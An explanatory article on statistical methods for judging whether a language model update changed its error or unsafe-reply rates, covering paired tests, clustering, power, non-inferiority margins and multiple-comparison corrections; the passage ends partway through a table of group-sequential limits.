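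Another 8-bit version of the same model flipped nearly as many answers (8.7%), but its accuracy rose very slightly, with a p-value of 0.60. This is a good argument against an earlier proposal to treat many flips as a sign of damage. Even rerunning the unchanged model flipped 1.3% of the answers.

Since only flips carry information about the difference, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose grade never varied. Without those questions, the benchmark still contained 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that the cache quantization caused. Dropping them saves money when an engineer is checking many compressed versions of one model. It seems risky for safety tests, because an update may create a new failure on a prompt that the old model handled safely all ten times.

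### One-sided or two-sided?

Kübler and colleagues say they deliberately chose a one-sided test because it is more sensitive to a fall in accuracy. As with the z-test, the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test can decide whether a result is significant. If 10 prompts failed only in the earlier run and 20 failed only in the later run, the p-value for a rise in unsafe replies is 0.049 with the one-sided test, while the two-sided test gives 0.099.

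A one-sided test for a rise in errors suits compression, because engineers rarely quantize a model to get better answers and would probably ship it whether accuracy stayed the same or improved. After a safety update, a fall in unsafe replies also matters, because the developer may want to claim it as an improvement, or it may mean that the grader has stopped catching unsafe replies. A one-sided test for a rise gives a p-value near 1 in both cases.

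*ARGORA* (2026), which presents a system that uses structured argument to correct a model's answers, applies the one-sided test in the other direction, to try to show that the system fixes more errors than it introduces. Here the smaller p-value makes the desired claim easier to support, and evidence of harm would appear only as a non-significant result. A two-sided test would be more convincing in such a case.

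An evaluator who mainly worries about a rise in the error rate can use a one-sided test with a cut-off of 0.025. This is as strict about a rise as a two-sided test at 0.05, and it removes the temptation to pick a direction just to get a smaller p-value.

### Asking each prompt several times

Suppose the evaluator has only 40 prompts and gives each one to the model 10 times. This also makes 400 trials, but ten replies to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than replies to ten different prompts.

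The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures the resemblance as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If r is 0, all prompts are equally likely to produce an error, and a second reply to the same prompt is as informative as a reply to a new one. If r is 1, every reply to a given prompt gets the same grade, so repeats add no information.

To see the effect on the standard error, take m replies to one prompt, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ²:

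Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)r)

For independent replies it would be just mσ². The extra factor is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 because people from the same household or district tend to give similar answers.

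If r is 0.5, the design effect for 10 replies per prompt is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 400 trials are then equivalent to about 400/5.5 = 73 independent ones, and the standard error is √5.5, or 2.3, times what the simple formula gives. If each run had used its own 40 prompts, with 10 replies to each, and the runs had produced 12 and 22 unsafe replies, this correction would raise the z-test's p-value from 0.08 to about 0.45. More repeats would hardly help, because with r at 0.5, 40 prompts can't provide more information than 40/0.5 = 80 independent trials, however many times each prompt is repeated.

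Repeated grading has the same limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked language models to judge the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the repeated judgments had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten of them provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments.

Published safety results don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts. The evaluators had sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the 4 is a number of prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. The card doesn't give the number of harmful replies, so readers can't calculate the share of *replies* that were harmful, which is closer to what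 users experience.

Suppose both runs put the same 40 prompts to the model 10 times each. The simplest correct method is to subtract each prompt's error rate in the first run from its error rate in the second, then calculate the standard error from the 40 differences. The evaluator shouldn't run McNemar's test on the 400 pairs of grades. A *permutation test* doesn't assume a normal distribution. It reverses the sign of each prompt's difference at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the average change is at least as large as the one observed. With one reply per prompt, this amounts to tossing a coin for each prompt whose grade changed, so it agrees with the exact McNemar test.

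### Noise from prompts and noise from replies

Miller's five recommendations in 2024 were to report standard errors, adjust them when questions come in groups, sample several replies to reduce noise, compare models question by question, and calculate before an evaluation how small a difference it could detect. Comparing question by question, or pairing, cancels much of the noise from the choice of prompts because both runs share them. Averaging several replies to each prompt reduces the noise from randomness in the replies, which pairing can't cancel because it is independent between the two models.

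For a single model with K replies to each of n questions, he writes the variance of the score as:

Var(score) = (variance between questions + average variance within a question/K)/n

If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Compared with one reply per question, averaging two replies cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance between questions remains.

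Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how freely a model varies its wording, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at low temperature. In a true-or-false test with the same even spread, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer. Its answer to each question is then always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one reply at the normal temperature, but averaging several replies to each question can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern on a coding benchmark. Total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the questions at the lower setting and from the replies at the higher one.

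Miller supplied the formulas but little data on how much averaging helps in practice. Wang measured both kinds of noise across many pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, the replies usually contribute more noise than the questions. In his example, two models each get about half of the 164 questions right on HumanEval, a coding test. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many replies as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

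His result also suggests that repeated replies are more useful than the calculation with 73 trials implies. In a paired comparison, the relevant r is the correlation of the before-and-after *differences*, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it for its own experiment. Much of what makes a prompt risky affects both versions and cancels in the difference. On one mathematics benchmark, Wang found that the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the replies, which implies an r below 0.2. Forty prompts asked ten times each would then be worth more than 140 independent pairs.

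He also says that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score on many evaluations. The split of 4 and 14 fits this well, with standard errors of 1.05 points for the difference and 0.85 and 1.14 for the separate runs. The split of 10 and 20 is noisier than the rule predicts. However, all his data come from tests of correct answers, so it isn't clear how well the rule holds for rare unsafe replies.

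Pairing can save a lot of prompts even without averaging. Kotawala made 40 comparisons among five small open models on four benchmarks and found that an unpaired design would typically need 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Miller's sample-size formula already assumes paired differences, though Kotawala presents this saving as an improvement on it.

McNemar's p-value, like the textbook standard error, suits the claim about the wider population of prompts. It can also be used for the narrower claim about these 400, but it then tends to be too large, because it treats real changes on individual prompts as noise.

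### Groups of related prompts

The design effect also applies to prompts that resemble each other, with m as the number of prompts in a group. Safety benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A set of 400 such prompts would be worth about 118 independent ones. He warns that this is an approximation for the variance, so an evaluator shouldn't use 118 as the number of trials in an exact test.

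For paired runs, Miller gives a *clustered standard error* that needs no separate estimate of r:

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum within the group of (dᵢ − d̄))²)

Here dᵢ is the change in grade on prompt i (1 for a new failure, −1 for a fixed one and 0 for no change), and d̄ is the average change. The formula adds up the deviations from d̄ within each group, then squares each group's total. If the prompts in a group all change in the same direction, their deviations add up and the standard error grows, whereas changes in different directions partly cancel.

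Suppose the 400 prompts are 100 requests, each worded four ways, and that 4 prompts failed only in the first run and 14 only in the second. The 14 new failures might be all four wordings of three requests and two wordings of a fourth, while the 4 fixed prompts are the four wordings of a fifth. McNemar's test treats these 18 changes as independent, but the number of independent changes is closer to five, since they come from five requests. Clustering by request gives a standard error of 2.05 percentage points, about twice the ordinary one, and raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.22.

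Even that may be too low. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups, and here only five groups contain any flips. Reading the replies to those five requests would be more useful than refining the p-value.

Even very weak correlations matter when groups are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, by its 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each. For one pair of models, the differences had a correlation of 0.036 within subjects, which gave a design effect of 31.5. The gap between these two models came mostly from particular subjects. Adjusting for the design effect raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap reliably from 432 to 13,621, which is more than the benchmark contains.

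Groups, like single prompts, can be treated as a fixed set or as a sample. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better on these 14 subjects, in these proportions, doesn't need the adjustment, and neither does one whose safety test has fixed categories of harm. The adjustment is much harder to avoid when the groups are rewordings or templates, because users will bring requests that the test's writers never thought of.

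### Has a particular prompt changed?

A flip doesn't prove that the model has become more or less likely to fail on that prompt. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but seven of the 18 verdicts flipped. The model hadn't changed, so those flips were noise.

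To find out which prompts have changed, the evaluator needs several replies to each one before and after the update. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrows a method from clinical psychology, where therapists want to know whether an individual patient has improved by more than the error in the questionnaire. The *reliable change index* for a prompt is:

index = (share correct after − share correct before)/standard error of the difference

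An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten replies per question from each model. The total rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. For Qwen, 306 questions improved reliably and 254 deteriorated. Much larger movements in both directions had mostly cancelled, leaving a small gain in the total. The losses were concentrated in physics for Llama and law for Qwen, while both improved in the other three subjects tested.

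The counts are less trustworthy because the method uses a single standard error for every question. More than half the questions were always right or always wrong in both versions, which lowers the estimate of noise. As a result, a shift of 2 replies in 10 counts as reliable. For a question that the model gets right half the time, two sets of ten replies will differ by at least 2 about 50% of the time even if nothing has changed. Keeping the false-alarm rate near 5% would require a threshold of 5 in 10.

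Cacioli checked his counts by shuffling the version labels, and reports that 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 229 improvements for Llama and 299 for Qwen. Keeping the number of changed questions fixed (426 and 560) and tossing a coin for the direction of each change would give almost exactly the same limits. If that is how the shuffle worked, it tested whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations, and couldn't show that the changes exceeded the noise. The paper also gives inconsistent totals of changed questions for Llama, 426 in one place and 591 in another.

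The main finding probably still holds, because many of the shifts were very large. About 300 Llama questions shifted by at least 4 replies in 10. Even if every reply to the 952 questions that could show a change had been a coin toss, chance would have produced only about 110 shifts of that size. Among the Qwen questions counted as changed, the median shift was 9 in 10.

He also compared the index with the usual practice of asking each question once, at temperature zero. For Llama, 179 of the 425 questions that the index marked as changed (42%) showed no flip in the single replies. Of the 329 questions that did flip, the index marked 83 (25%) as unchanged. Since the index marks too many questions as changed, some of the 179 were probably not real changes. Still, a prompt's failure rate can rise from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10 while its single reply stays the same.

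An evaluator can apply a stricter version to unsafe replies by running Fisher's test on each prompt. With ten replies in each run, a prompt with no unsafe replies in the first run must have at least five in the second for a two-sided p-value below 0.05 (five gives 0.033 and four gives 0.087). Ten replies per run can therefore reveal only large changes on a single prompt. Detecting smaller changes requires more replies or testing a group of similar prompts together.

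## How large a change could the test have missed?

A whole run can miss a real change, just as a handful of replies to one prompt can. The z-test's p-value of 0.08 in the running example doesn't show that the update left the rate of unsafe replies unchanged. The observed rise of 2.5 points is halfway between 0 and 5, so a true rise of 5 points would explain it about as well as no rise.

A p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it, as Halsey explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (2025), a guide for biologists. Researchers often forget this. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as a sign that no effect existed. This estimate may be somewhat high, because when an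 article made several statements about such results, the coders picked the most revealing one, which was often the mistaken one. Still, only 4% to 8% of articles explicitly said that the study might have missed a real effect.

*Statistical significance and its critics* points out that a test may have little chance of giving a significant result even when a meaningful effect exists. A non-significant result is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected a change large enough to matter, so the evaluator needs to know the test's power.

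### How many trials does each run need?

Suppose the underlying rates are p₁ and p₂, and each of two independent runs has n trials. The standard error (SE) of the difference is:

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

At the two-sided 5% level, a rise is significant if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 SE. Observed differences scatter around the true one in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 0.84 SE above the threshold:

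p₂ − p₁ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

Substituting the formula for SE and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. For a two-sided 1% level, 2.58 replaces 1.96.

With rates of 3.0% and 5.5%, the formula gives about 1,020 trials per run, more than 2.5 times as many as the evaluator used. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 trials per run, and detecting one from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500.

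When errors are rare, detecting a doubling takes roughly 23.5/p₁ trials per run, where p₁ is the error rate in the first run. The evaluator therefore needs about 24 errors in the first run and 47 in the second, however rare the errors are. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies, that takes about 235,000 trials per run.

The same reasoning gives the power of a completed test. With 400 trials per run, a true rise from 3.0% to 5.5% is 1.76 standard errors, which is 0.20 below the threshold of 1.96. About 42% of a bell curve lies more than 0.20 standard errors above its centre, so the evaluator had only a 42% chance of detecting the rise.

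| True rate after the update (3% before) | Power with 400 trials per run | Trials per run for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 5,300 |
| 5% | 30% | 1,500 |
| 5.5% | 42% | 1,020 |
| 6% | 54% | 750 |
| 7% | 74% | 460 |
| 8% | 88% | 320 |

The *smallest detectable change* is the smallest true change that a test has a stated chance of finding, usually 80%. For two runs of 400 replies each and a starting rate of 3%, it is a rise of about 4.4 percentage points. If the rate of unsafe replies doubled to 6%, the test would miss the change nearly half the time.

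The smallest difference a test can reliably detect is roughly 2.8 times the standard error of the estimated difference. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how an AI system's stored memories shift between models, uses this approximation to estimate that it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.033 on its scale. It observed a difference of 0.009, and would have needed 10 to 15 times as many cases to detect a true difference that small. The paper therefore concludes that its null result could mean either no effect or an effect too small to detect.

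The sample size n should be the number of trials in *each* run, but it is easy to use the wrong number. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tests whether emotional stories sway a model's decisions, gives a smallest detectable change of 2.2 points in its text and 1.6 in a figure caption for the same 14,618 trials. Splitting the trials equally between two conditions gives 2.2, and counting all of them in both gives 1.6. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a privacy evaluation of AI agents, gives 11.7 points for 117 trials. That figure seems to come from the formula for comparing one group with a known rate. With 117 trials in each of two groups, the smallest detectable change would be about 1.4 times as large.

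The power of 42% is the chance that the test would find a significant change if the true rates were 3.0% and 5.5%. It adds no evidence about whether they are. Power calculated from the observed change only restates the p-value, since in a z-test a p-value of 0.05 always gives power of about 50% and a larger p-value gives less. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) advise against this practice in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a study of power in language-model research. It is better to calculate power for the smallest rise that would matter in use, and to choose that rise before seeing the result.

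### Power when both runs share prompts

For paired runs, the standard error depends on the share of flips. If f is that share and d is the true change in the error rate, the formula for 80% power becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − d²)/d²

Detecting a rise of 2.5 points takes about 560 prompts if the flip rate is 4.5% (18 flips in 400 prompts). If the flip rate is 7.5%, it takes about 930, not many fewer than the 1,020 needed for independent runs. The exact McNemar test requires somewhat more prompts than the formula gives.

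The two error rates are therefore no longer enough to plan a run. Kübler and colleagues explain that the number of questions needed for a 95% chance of detecting a 0.2-point drop in accuracy depends on the flip rate. With their one-sided test at the 5% level, a user would need about 35,000 questions at the 1.3% flip rate of the unchanged model when rerun, and 244,000 at the 9.0% flip rate of the quantized cache.

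An evaluator can estimate the flip rate from earlier comparisons. Card and colleagues found that the agreement between two models on the practice questions of a reading test predicted their agreement on the final questions, with a correlation of 0.99. Without earlier data, the evaluator can still calculate limits from the two error rates. If the rates are 3.0% and 5.5%, between 2.5% and 8.5% of prompts must flip. Within those limits, the formula for independent runs is a reasonable cautious choice.

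Asking each prompt several times also increases power. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one reply per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. He also suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that gives 969 for a 3-point difference. But that calculation assumes no randomness in the replies. Adding the amount of randomness from his 198-question example, with one reply per question, raises the requirement to about 3,900. (His calculation also contains a slip in the other direction, since the correlation of 0.5 he assumes would give 727 questions instead of 969.)

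Many benchmarks are too small to measure the differences people use them for. Card and colleagues estimated that MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, could reliably detect a gain over the best model of the time only if it was at least about 1.6 points. Papers that claimed an improvement on MRPC reported an average gain of 0.6 points.

### Ruling out a rise that matters

To show that an update has *not* made a model meaningfully worse, an evaluator can use a *non-inferiority test*. Before the run, they choose a *margin*, the largest rise in the error rate they would tolerate. The null hypothesis is that the true rise is at least as large as the margin, instead of the usual hypothesis of no change, and the model passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the whole confidence interval for the change lies below the margin.

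In the running example, the 95% interval is −0.3 to +5.3 points. With a margin of 2 points, the model fails because the interval extends well above 2. This doesn't prove that the true rise exceeds 2 points, since the interval also includes zero, so the evaluator needs more trials. With a margin of 6 points, the model passes, but that margin would allow the rate of unsafe replies to triple from 3% to 9%, so passing isn't very reassuring.

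Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm, which can't be calculated with a statistical formula. If users send a million requests of the kind tested, a 2-point rise means 20,000 more unsafe replies. An evaluator who sees the interval before choosing the margin can always pick one just above the interval's upper end. Murphy and colleagues report that none of the 599 psychology articles they examined specified the smallest effect that would matter.

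Evaluators also have to choose the confidence level beforehand. A 95% interval corresponds to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, and a 90% interval, which some evaluators use, corresponds to one at the 5% level. The 90% interval for the example is 0.2 to 4.8 points, so with a margin of 5 points the model would pass using the 90% interval but fail using the 95% interval.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used a non-inferiority test to check whether a method for speeding up models had weakened their refusals. It set a margin of 3 points and tested three models on 889 harmful requests not used in the design. The share of harmful replies rose by 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points. The first two models passed. The third failed even though its rise was below the margin, because the data couldn't rule out a true rise of 3 points or more. The researchers fixed the analysis before generating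 these replies, but they report choosing the 3-point margin after two models had run in the main study, so early results could have influenced it.

A statistically significant increase can also pass a non-inferiority test. If two runs of 20,000 trials gave error rates of 3.0% and 3.5%, the increase would be highly significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase would end below 0.9 percentage points. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the evaluator could conclude that the model has become worse, but by no more than they had agreed to accept.

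An *equivalence test* checks whether the change is small in both directions, so the whole interval must lie between minus and plus the margin. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, used one to compare ways of choosing which frames of a video a model sees. On 900 questions, one method beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to +4.1. This counts as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but would not with a margin of 3. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) set a margin of 2 points in advance for one experiment. For an earlier experiment without a margin, the paper takes intervals that include zero to mean only that it detected no effect.

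Non-inferiority tests usually suit safety better than equivalence tests, because few people would reject an update for reducing unsafe replies. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether AI graders can replace human ones. In its simulation, graders better than the humans passed 98% of the time under non-inferiority and 3% under equivalence. Equivalence tests also need more data. If the true rate is 3% in both runs, the margin is 2 percentage points and the test uses 95% intervals, 80% power takes about 1,140 trials per run for non-inferiority and 1,530 for equivalence.

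### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Suppose a developer can release an update only if it passes a safety evaluation. One rule passes the update unless unsafe replies have risen significantly. A stricter rule passes it only if the developer shows that the rise is below 2 points. The table gives the approximate chance of passing under each rule, for a model whose rate was 3% before the update:

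| True change | Trials per run | Passes unless the rise is significant | Passes if shown to be below 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 98% | 38% |
| Rise of 2.5 points | 400 | 58% | 1% |
| None | 2,000 | 98% | 96% |
| Rise of 2.5 points | 2,000 | 2% | under 1% |

The two rules nearly always agree when each run has 2,000 trials. With 400 trials per run, the first rule allows more than half of the updates that raise the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, while the stricter rule blocks most of the updates that leave the error rate unchanged.

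The best argument for the first rule is that blocking updates can cause harm. An update might fix a known attack, and the stricter rule would delay it if the evaluator couldn't run enough trials. The stricter rule needs many more trials if the update causes a small but tolerable rise in the error rate. Showing that a true rise of 1 point is below a 2-point margin takes about 5,300 trials per run for 80% power. The first rule also needs no margin, which a developer might set too generously.

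But the first rule rewards weak testing. If the developer cuts each run from 400 trials to 100, the chance of passing an update with a 2.5-point rise in error rate goes up from 58% to about 86%. This is a bad incentive when the developer chooses how much to test and other people suffer the harm. A similar objection arose in a dispute over whether a virus threatens wild salmon. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises a laboratory study for using non-significant results to reject three hypotheses about how fighting off viruses might harm fish.

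Small increases can also build up unnoticed. Suppose five updates each raise the rate of unsafe replies by 1 point, taking it from 3% to 8%, and the evaluator compares each version with the one before it, using fresh runs of 400. There is about a 61% chance that none of the five comparisons is significant. Comparing the last version directly with the first would detect the rise 88% of the time. The stricter rule has the same weakness, since each update could raise the rate by less than the margin. The evaluator should therefore also compare new versions with a fixed earlier one.

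For severe harms, the developer should probably have to show that any rise is below the margin, because the developer, unlike users, can pay for more trials. For mild harms that are easy to reverse, the first rule seems acceptable if the evaluation had at least 80% power to detect a rise that people agreed in advance would matter. Otherwise, a pass may only mean that the developer ran too few trials.

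### Why small runs exaggerate significant changes

Low power also inflates the estimated size of the changes that a test detects. With 400 trials per run and a true rise from 3.0% to 5.5%, the observed rise has to be about 2.8 points or more to be significant, so every significant rise is larger than the true rise of 2.5 points. On average, significant rises would be about 3.8 points, or 1.5 times the true rise.

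The exaggeration is worse for smaller changes. If the true rise is 1 point, only about 12% of comparisons give a significant result, and the significant rises average 3.2 points. About 1 significant result in 40 would wrongly suggest that the model had become safer. With 2,000 trials per run and a true rise of 2.5 points, the exaggeration is only about 2%.

The statisticians Gelman and Carlin call this factor the *exaggeration ratio*. Card and colleagues estimate it for a paired comparison in which a new model is 2 points better and the two models differ on 10% of questions. With 500 questions, the power is about 25% and significant results exaggerate the gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

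Small samples are unreliable even when nobody selects the significant results. Lin compared results on the first 200 video questions with those on all 900. Three of the four differences were larger on the smaller set, by a factor of up to 3.8, and the fourth changed direction. One gain was 6.5 points on the 200 questions but only 1.7 on all 900. Some of this may be because the methods were developed on those 200 questions. But when Lin drew random sets of 200 from the 900, the overall effect reversed direction in 35.8% of them.

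An exaggerated result can also make the next study too small. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) warns against planning experiments around estimates from low-powered ones. Suppose the true rise is 1 point, but an evaluator sees a significant rise of 3.2 points and plans a follow-up to detect a rise of that size with 80% power. The formula gives about 670 trials per run, but a follow-up of that size has only a 17% chance of detecting the true rise. If it finds no significant rise, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the first result was a false alarm. It would be safer to plan the follow-up around the smallest rise that matters, and to report its estimate whether or not it is significant.

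## How should many rates or repeated runs be judged together?

Safety evaluations usually report many error rates, such as one for each category of harm, and evaluators may repeat the whole set weekly or daily. A cut-off of 0.05 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in one comparison, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. If an update changes nothing and an evaluator tests 20 independent categories, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Over 30 independent daily tests, it is 79%.

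In practice, results for different categories are rarely independent, because the categories share a model and often a grader. False alarms therefore tend to occur together, so fewer comparisons have at least one false alarm, but more have several. The expected average is still one false alarm for every 20 tests.

### Three corrections for many categories

Suppose an evaluator gives both versions of a model the same prompts in five invented categories of harm and applies the exact McNemar test to each category. The last three columns show the threshold each p-value must meet under three common corrections.

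| Category | Failed only before | Failed only after | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 12 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Fraud | 1 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Self-harm | 3 | 13 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Privacy | 7 | 18 | 0.043 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Hate speech | 6 | 8 | 0.791 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

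With no correction, four of the five categories show a significant change. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/5 = 0.01, and only the change in the weapons category is still significant. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays at or below 5% even if the categories are related.

*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee but can flag more. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. Here it flags weapons and fraud and stops at self-harm. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose three of the five categories haven't changed. The method can flag at most two categories before it reaches one of those three, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value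 that small is at most 5%. Holm's method flags everything Bonferroni does, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that it is easier to explain.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/5, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/5, and so on. It flags the category with the largest p-value that meets its limit and every category with a smaller p-value, here weapons, fraud and self-harm. Its guarantee is weaker: if the tests are independent, false alarms make up on average at most 5% of the flagged categories, counting a comparison with no flags as zero. The chance of at least one false alarm can be well above 5% when many other categories have really changed.

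All three corrections increase the number of missed changes. If a single test would detect a real change 80% of the time, Bonferroni reduces that to 59% with five categories and 41% with 20. Restoring the 80% detection rate with 20 categories takes about 1.9 times as many trials in each category. Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg miss fewer real changes than Bonferroni, especially when several categories have changed.

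A Bonferroni correction is most likely to miss changes in rare harms. With 20 categories, the p-value for each must fall below 0.0025 to count as significant. If nine prompts in a category fail only after the update and none fails only before, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.004, so the increase would not count as significant despite nine new failures.

For an internal check, Benjamini-Hochberg is probably the best choice, because a false alarm leads only to a fresh run on the flagged categories. A public claim that a particular harm has increased needs the stricter guarantee of Holm's method. If one harm matters far more than the others, the evaluator can also divide the 5% unevenly in advance, for example with a cut-off of 0.03 for weapons and 0.005 for each of the other four.

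### One verdict from several benchmarks

A developer may only want to know whether an update has made a model worse anywhere. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to answer this with a single p-value, all using the one-sided McNemar test they apply to compressed models.

The *pooled test* adds up the flips from every benchmark and treats them as one large test. The *max drop test* calculates a score for each benchmark:

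z = (answers lost − answers gained)/√(answers lost + answers gained)

It takes the largest z and then simulates what chance would do. A computer tosses a coin for every flip on every benchmark and records the largest z, thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the largest z is at least as high as the observed one. (A sentence in the paper has this inequality backwards, but its algorithm has it right.)

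*Fisher's method*, which is separate from Fisher's exact test, combines the p-values from T independent benchmarks:

χ² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

If nothing has changed, this sum roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. Three benchmarks with p-values of 0.10 each, none significant alone, give a combined p-value of 0.03.

Kübler and colleagues simulated up to 20 benchmarks of 500 to 10,000 questions, with 1,000 experiments for each setting. The pooled test detected damage most often when it affected every benchmark equally, and the max drop test did best when it affected only one. Fisher's method came between them in both cases. A rough calculation for 20 benchmarks of 5,250 questions, with 10% of answers flipping, shows how large the gap can be. If 52% of the flips on every benchmark are losses, the pooled test detects the damage about 99% of the time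 and the max drop test about 46%. If 58% of the flips on one benchmark are losses and the rest of the benchmarks have evenly split flips, the pooled test detects it about 20% of the time and the max drop test about 80%.

Both patterns appeared in their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. The model with the quantized cache lost correct answers on three large benchmarks, and the pooled test gave the smallest p-value of the three tests. A version with 8-bit weights lost 17 correct answers and gained 4 on GPQA, a science test, but gains on two larger benchmarks offset most of that loss. The pooled p-value was 0.21, while max drop and Fisher's method both gave about 0.01.

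One rule is to flag a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni bound limits the chance of a false alarm to 15%, and the true chance is usually lower because the tests often agree. A developer who wants a 5% limit could use a cut-off of about 0.017 for each test.

The rule doesn't correct for the number of models tested, and the paper compares 17 variants with their baselines. It presents a 0.3-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter model, with a pooled p-value of 0.025, as evidence that the tests can detect very small losses. If all 17 comparisons count, that p-value is above its Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 0.021, so the drop isn't significant. Four of the comparisons are reruns or changes of hardware or software that should not affect accuracy. Without them, the limit rises to 0.027 and the drop is significant. Neither choice is clearly wrong, so evaluators should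 decide which tests belong together before they see the p-values.

For safety evaluations, relying on a pooled test alone is risky because a fall in one kind of harm can hide a rise in another. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitored simulated streams of model replies in which quality dropped on a single topic. A test that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop at any of three sampling rates. Separate tests for each topic, with a Bonferroni correction, did detect it.

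### Looking before the run is finished

An evaluator who gets the running example's p-value of 0.08 may want to add 400 trials to each run and test again on all 800 trials per run. They would not have done this after a significant result, so the second test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the error rate has not changed, retesting after a nonsignificant first result raises the overall false alarm rate from 5% to 8.3%. With five tests evenly spaced as the data accumulate, the rate is 14%, and with 20 it is 25%. These rates are lower than for the same number of independent tests because each test reuses the earlier trials. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is eventually certain.

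The ordinary p-value assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance, so it is not valid if they stop as soon as a result is significant.

Dashboards often make the problem worse by testing a rolling window of recent results every time a new result arrives. Li applied a z-test in this way to streams in which nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of them. That share would have been higher if the streams had run longer. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 detections came before the change.

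*Group-sequential limits* fix this when the evaluator can plan the looks in advance. Two well-known sets of limits keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across five evenly spaced looks:

| Look | p-value needed (Pocock) | p-value needed (O'Brien-Fleming) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
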